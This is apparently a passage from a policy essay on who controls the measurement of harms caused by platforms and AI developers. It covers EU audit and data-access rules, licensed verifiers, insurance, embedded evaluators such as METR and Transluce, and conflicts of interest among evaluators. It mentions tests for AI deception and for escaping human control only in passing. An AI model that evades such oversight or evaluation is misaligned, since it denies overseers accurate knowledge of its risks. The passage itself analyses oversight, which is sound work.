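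A technology company has the data, knows the product, and can act on a result the same day. An outsider with a small sample and no access to the company's data may produce a figure that is independent but wrong. A sponsor with money can also run a more careful study than an academic without it, as the drug companies' better blinding shows.

These cases are better evidence that companies can measure harm than that they will report it. Asbestos companies and Exxon kept their findings to themselves, and decades passed before governments acted. The cases are also unrepresentative. The public hears about internal research mainly when it found something serious and somebody leaked it, so careless or reassuring studies rarely become public.

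Punishing companies for what they find can also discourage them from doing research. Four Meta employees told the US Congress that the company's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children using its virtual reality products, to avoid trouble with regulators. They also alleged that Meta had deleted evidence of harm, and Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. Whether or not these allegations are true, a company that expects every internal survey to become evidence in court has a reason to run fewer surveys. Readers who dismiss all company research as tainted give it another reason, because honest work then earns no credit.

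### The critics' interests

People who challenge a company's figures can also gain from the result. Plaintiffs want damages, and rival companies want customers. Cohere therefore had an interest in the leaderboard dispute, and Anthropic had one in how its competitors ranked. Firms that sell testing can get more business if products look unsafe.

Campaigners have causes to promote. Faunalytics' *Meat Industry Influence On Nutrition Research*, written largely for animal advocates, repeats the original paper's mistaken claim that studies with industry ties were "16 times more likely" to favour meat. Faunalytics had little reason to question a number that suited its argument.

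Teimouri and colleagues received no funding for the work and declared no financial ties to anyone with an interest in it, but they misread the odds ratio, which made their finding sound about twice as strong as it was. Habit explains this better than any motive, because researchers in many fields make the same mistake. When a company makes a similar mistake in its own favor, people should check whether researchers with no stake in the result also make it before calling it deception.

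## Arranging measurement so that the measured company does not control it

Critics, plaintiffs and rival firms have interests of their own, so handing a measurement to just any outsider would not solve the problem. It is better to list the decisions that can distort a result and identify which ones someone else could make. The six decisions are which harm to ask about, which metric to use, which data to test, who does the testing, who pays, and what to publish. The company still has to supply access, because nobody else can.

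The Gujarat trial no longer let factories choose or pay their own testers, and most of the false reports stopped. But the law there had already defined the harm and how to measure it, by limiting the particles in a factory's smoke to a set number of milligrams. No such number exists for bullying on an app or deception by an AI model. A reform that copied only the Gujarat rules would still let the company define the harm, and that definition was the main issue in the dispute over Meta's prevalence figures.

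### What each arrangement takes away

The table shows who usually holds each power. Real schemes vary.

| Arrangement | Harm and metric | Data | Tester | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of ties | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| Audit the company pays for | The law, or the company's own policy | Auditor can ask for more | Company | Company | The law or the contract |
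| Pooled fund with assigned testers | Whoever runs the fund | Tester | Fund | All companies jointly | Fund |
| Licensed private verifier | Government sets the goal, verifier the metric | Verifier | Company, from a licensed list | Company | Terms of the licence |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer | Company, through its premium | Often nobody has to publish |
| Government institute | Institute | Institute, if it can get access | Institute | Taxpayers | Institute |
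| Legal access to data | Researcher | Researcher, within legal limits | Researcher | Researcher's funder | Researcher |

Disclosure takes nothing away from the company. It is still worth having because it is cheap and tells readers where to look.

A pooled fund stops any one company from punishing a tester by withholding a fee. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, with the first money coming through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. This would help when one company wants a lenient tester, but it would help less if the association also decided what the fund paid for, because it could then decline to fund tests for a harm that every AI company would prefer to leave unmeasured. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*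 (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, which avoids this problem if the companies don't run it.

### Audits and data access under European law

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit firm's fee cannot depend on the result. The firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to for the next 12. It can audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row.

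These rules are sensible, but the platform still picks and pays its auditor, which is the arrangement the trial changed. Gujarat's old system had a stricter limit of three years, and its auditors still invented readings. The comparison is not exact, because a global accounting firm has more reputation to lose than a small Indian laboratory. The European rules also don't require anyone to repeat a random share of the auditor's work.

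The Act names broad harms that platforms must consider, including harm to minors and to people's mental well-being. Each platform then writes its own assessment of those risks, and the auditor checks whether the platform did so properly. The law therefore partly limits which harms a platform can choose to assess, but largely lets the platform decide how to measure them. The rules on publication are stricter. The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, and if it removes confidential passages, it must give regulators the full version and its reasons for removing them.

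Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act removes more of the company's control. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for a platform's internal data to study risks to people in the EU. The researchers choose the question and the metric. The platform has 15 days to object, and only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge.

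Under the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators can require very large platforms to give vetted researchers access to data. This is nearly the opposite of "independence by permission", which is how the observer of Meta's 2020 election project described it. A related clause covers data that anyone can see on a platform, such as public posts. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to this public data.

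Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers see what happened on a platform, but it doesn't let them change the feed for a random group of users, which limits what they can learn about cause. They also need a way to check that the data is complete. A legal right to data would not by itself have revealed that users were missing from the dataset Facebook gave Social Science One.

### Illinois and the case for rigorous audits

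Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits. Illinois already has a law that will require large developers of frontier AI (the most capable systems) to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described this requirement as the first of its kind in any American state. If developers choose and pay the auditors, as audited companies normally do, the law will prevent them from avoiding outside scrutiny but leave them most of their other control over it.

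Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for going further in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that publishing more information cannot be enough, because many important details are legitimately secret and need an expert to interpret. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and possible buyers under strict terms, so they could show them to safety auditors too. The auditors would examine the whole organisation, including models that only staff use, and would choose their own metrics instead of confirming the company's.

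Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, with auditors taking less on trust at each higher level. The first level matches the best current practice. At the second, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to do an audit at the third or fourth level.

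To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. It also recommends a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms.

The weak point is how auditors are paid. Brundage and colleagues say only that the field should "urgently" explore ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but the Gujarat evidence suggests that a reform should address this early. Several of these researchers also work for organisations that assess AI companies, or might do so, and that would gain business if audits became compulsory.

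A second difficulty, which no payment rule would solve, is that AI auditors lack settled standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Accountants can check figures against existing rules, but AI auditors often have to develop the rules first, and a company with a stake in those rules will want to influence them.

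### Licensed verifiers or insurers

Under a rival plan, the government would set safety goals and license private organisations to certify developers that meet them. Freedman and Hadfield, who object to AI companies evaluating themselves, both support versions of this plan, and Freedman runs Fathom, the non-profit that drafted a model law. Private verifiers would compete and could update technical standards faster than a legislature.

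AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by the Institute for Law and AI, describes three legislative efforts to introduce verifiers for AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. California's SB 813, which would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, failed this session. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot program with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it.

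The article objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifier. Licensing sets a minimum standard, but a developer could still pick the most lenient licensed verifier. The legal protection makes this more serious, because a lenient certificate would then weaken the claims of people the product had harmed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) also warns of a system that protects AI companies more than people.

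The article prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a danger loses its own money. A verifier gets the same fee whether it is right or wrong, while for an insurer

average yearly profit = premium − (chance of an accident × payout) − running costs

Suppose a product has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $500 million accident. Insurance claims would average $5 million a year. An insurer that believed the company when it said the chance was 0.1 percent might charge $1 million, and would lose at least $4 million a year on average. The insurer therefore has a reason to test the product itself, and the company gains little by finding a gullible insurer if such insurers go out of business.

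This works best for accidents that are fairly common and not too large. Suppose instead that a product has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the expected payout is only $1 million, so the insurer has a financial reason to care about only 1 percent of the expected damage. The insurer also has no past claims from which to estimate the chance of a new kind of catastrophe.

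Insurers pay only for harm that a victim can prove in court. Investigators can inspect the wreck after a bad car repair, but it is hard to show that an app caused one teenager's depression, even if it raised the rate of depression across a whole state. Insurers also compete on their knowledge of risk, so they have a reason to keep their measurements secret. A government could require them to publish their measurements, but the companies they insure would probably object. Insurance would be a useful addition to public measurement for ordinary accidents, but a poor replacement for it.

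### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of its own staff, and the heads of several rivals also called for embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had started work on these terms. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

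The arrangement soon produced a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which Anthropic had not concluded. This suggests that METR was not just trying to please the company.

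Readers cannot check METR's reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. The contract let METR state this, and METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. This is an improvement on METR's test of an earlier model that September. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary of that test before METR approved it.

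OpenAI followed in November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms, which makes it possible to see who holds each power:

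| Power | Terms of the six-week pilot |
|---|---|
| Harm | Both sides agreed that Transluce would review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception |
| Metric | Transluce can use some of its own tests |
| Data | Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides |
| Tester | OpenAI must approve each member of the team |
| Payment | No fee, but OpenAI provides computing, devices and a workspace |
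| Publication | Transluce controls the text, OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

OpenAI keeps much of the control over data and staff and some control over publication. Two useful safeguards are that Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and that an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious weakness, because a company's most capable model is often one it hasn't released.

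Embedded evaluators cannot force a company to do anything. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its government supervisor. Gyges's objection holds however honest METR is, and only a law could resolve it.

### The evaluators' standard, clause by clause

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard with a checklist that evaluators can fill in to show the conditions they worked under. In September 2026 it published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which more than 100 people signed and which is stricter than AEF-1 on some points.

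| Subject | Rule | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | AEF-1 §2.2: the company had no "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The letter bans any reward that depends on the findings | Support that falls short of control, such as free computing |
| Employment | AEF-1 §2.4(5) asks whether staff "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor | A job that ended last month, or one that starts next month |
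| Ownership | AEF-1 §2.4(3) requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake in them. The letter rules out ownership by leading AI companies | Under AEF-1 alone, control by a competitor |
| Publication | The letter wants findings and evidence released after a time-limited check for secrets | A company's broad reading of "intellectual property" |

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the search for industry ties in social media research, examines the AEF-1 standard. His strongest objection is that its employment question covers only the present, while scientific journals ask about ties from the past few years. He gives three examples. One evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. A former OpenAI consultant later co-wrote a Transluce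 report that tested an OpenAI model he had worked on. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR helped with a report that covered OpenAI, and his old job did not appear in the checklist.

These people may have done nothing wrong, and METR itself disclosed the job talks. A careful evaluator would also read AEF-1's general clause on disclosing potential conflicts as covering a job offer, but a checklist is meant to help less careful evaluators. Adding "in the past four years, or under discussion" to the question would close most of this gap with almost no extra work.

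On ownership, Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, which received investment from Anthropic in 2025 and is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not by itself bar the assessment. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Still, an investor that competes with the assessed company could gain from a harsh report, whereas the usual conflict of interest favors a lenient one.

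He also argues that AEF-1 cannot address the pressure on evaluators who hope to be invited back. For example, OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce may be writing its first report while OpenAI decides how much to show it next time. Disclosure cannot remove that pressure. The Forum's letter asks companies not to retaliate against unflattering findings, but a company can just be slow to renew an agreement. A legal right to return, like the one bank supervisors have, would work better.

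### The evaluators' own ties

Bak-Coleman's last objection is about donors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the links between AI companies, evaluators and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has spent heavily on AI safety. The paper finds that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities, which fund the evaluators, and that staff move between all three. AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose what their donors own.

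He expects people to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. That would weaken the financial motive, but the public would still have to trust that it had happened. He suggests imagining the same arrangement with oil companies, which few people would accept.

The comparison is a fair test of appearances but weaker evidence of bias, because it isn't obvious which way a donor's interests would push an evaluator. Many of these donors support AI safety work because they believe advanced AI is extremely dangerous, and an evaluator who shared that belief or wanted to please the donors might exaggerate a risk. Shares in an AI company would push the other way, so readers need to know about both the beliefs and the shares.

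METR has disclosed ties that a checklist would miss. SE Gyges quotes its statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR also states on its website that companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Apollo Research has a closer tie. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint studies with OpenAI, at least one of them recent enough that the leading journals' rules would require its disclosure.

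Evaluators can be closely connected to each other even when none has ties to an AI company. A METR board member, for instance, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Evaluators that share friends, funders and training are likely to overlook the same harms, so four of them may find little more than one would. An AI company that wants a broad check could include evaluators from consumer protection, medicine or labour research.

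### Government testers

A government institute can take more of the six powers away from the measured company than any other tester can. When Britain's AI Security Institute checked OpenAI's "Critical" rating, it built its own target network, used its own staff and published the result. Taxpayers funded its work, so it didn't need OpenAI as a customer.

It did need OpenAI's cooperation to test the models with their safeguards off. The EU may make such access compulsory. Draft rules under its AI Act would entitle the European Commission to inspect a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the systems it runs on, and anything else the company's employees can access, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). The institute welcomes this because some dangers don't show up when testers can only ask a model questions.

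Governments have interests too. A ministry that wants investment from AI companies, or has bought their products, may not welcome a bad result. The American counterpart of Britain's AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helps industry develop voluntary standards. Its parent agency, NIST, lists promoting innovation and reflecting "American values" among the aims of its international work. These aims don't prevent honest testing, but an institute is safer from pressure if it must publish on a fixed schedule. Institutes in different countries can also check one another. AISI (2026) reports that an international network of such institutes has completed its first guidance on good practice for outside evaluators.

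### A harm survey that the platform does not control

Meta's 2021 survey of bad experiences on Instagram shows how useful it is to ask users directly. The following design keeps the survey but limits the platform's role to supplying access.

1. **Harm.** A regulator proposes a list of harms, invites public comments and publishes its reasons for every harm it leaves out. Suppose the list includes unwanted sexual advances to users aged 13 to 15.
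2. **Metric.** A national statistics office writes the questions and fixes the main figure before anyone collects data. Here it is the share of people in that age group who received an advance in the past seven days.
3. **Data.** The platform supplies a complete list of accounts under code numbers, with ages. The office compares the total with other figures for the platform's users, then draws a random sample each week. The platform delivers the invitations, but the answers go straight to the office.
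4. **Tester.** The office assigns a survey firm by lottery. A second firm repeats a random fifth of the interviews.
5. **Payment.** All large platforms pay a levy into a public fund, and the fund pays the firms a fixed fee plus a bonus for accuracy.
6. **Publication.** The office publishes on a date set a year ahead. The platform gets two weeks to point out errors or private information, and the office prints its comments but makes the final decision.

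Sampling every week makes it harder for the platform to alter the product for the test. Each question covers the seven days before the invitation, so the platform learns who is in the sample only after those days have passed. To improve the yearly figure, the platform would have to make the app safer for all young users for most of the year.

The survey need not be huge. If the true share is 13 percent, roughly the corrected figure from Meta's own survey, 2,000 answers give a margin of error of about

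2 × √(0.13 × 0.87 / 2,000) ≈ 1.5 percentage points

With one in five people answering, the office would have to invite 10,000 a year, or about 190 a week.

Taking control away from the company does not fix every error. Suppose 20 percent of unaffected teenagers answer the survey, but embarrassment lowers the response rate to 10 percent among those who received an advance. If 13 percent had actually received one, the survey would find about 7 percent. The office could check for this bias by trying much harder to reach a small random sample of those who did not reply. It could also compare the result with a survey done in schools, which can be run without the platform's cooperation.

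The platform could still sabotage its one remaining task, for instance by leaving accounts off the list or sending invitations where nobody sees them. Test accounts would reveal some of this, and the regulator would need the power to fine the company for it.

The same division of roles works for an AI safety test. A public body would choose which danger to test for, write secret questions and set the pass mark. An assigned tester would run the questions on the version that customers use. The developer would supply the model and technical help. It would see the result before publication but could not block its release.

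### The costs

Outside measurement is slower than internal measurement. METR's review of the models that Anthropic had on 15 July 2026, for example, came out on 5 November, almost four months later. Outside testing should not replace internal testing, and a company that finds a serious danger should not have to wait for an assigned auditor before acting.

More access also creates more places from which secrets can leak. The Cambridge Analytica scandal began with an outsider's app. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but the theft of an unreleased model would be far more serious. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, matches kinds of access to the risks each creates. The risk is real, although Google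 supported the study and AI companies benefit when access looks risky. Outsiders can reduce it by working on the company's premises, as Transluce will at OpenAI, but this makes them more dependent on the company.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. The Gujarat researchers paid auditors nearly twice the usual fee, but even that was small compared with the cost of running a factory. A levy to fund careful surveys and tests would be a tiny share of revenue for an AI developer or a large platform.

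For its September test, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten working days of access for its own tests. Independent expertise is also hard to find, because many of the people who know how to examine an advanced model learned to do so at the companies that build them. A strict four-year cooling-off period would exclude some of the best testers, but without any cooling-off period, someone could assess a company they left last month. A reasonable compromise is to let recent employees explain how the systems work but not help decide the conclusions. American heart specialists follow a similar rule when they write treatment guidelines. Bak-Coleman notes that a panel member with a relevant company tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations that tie affects.
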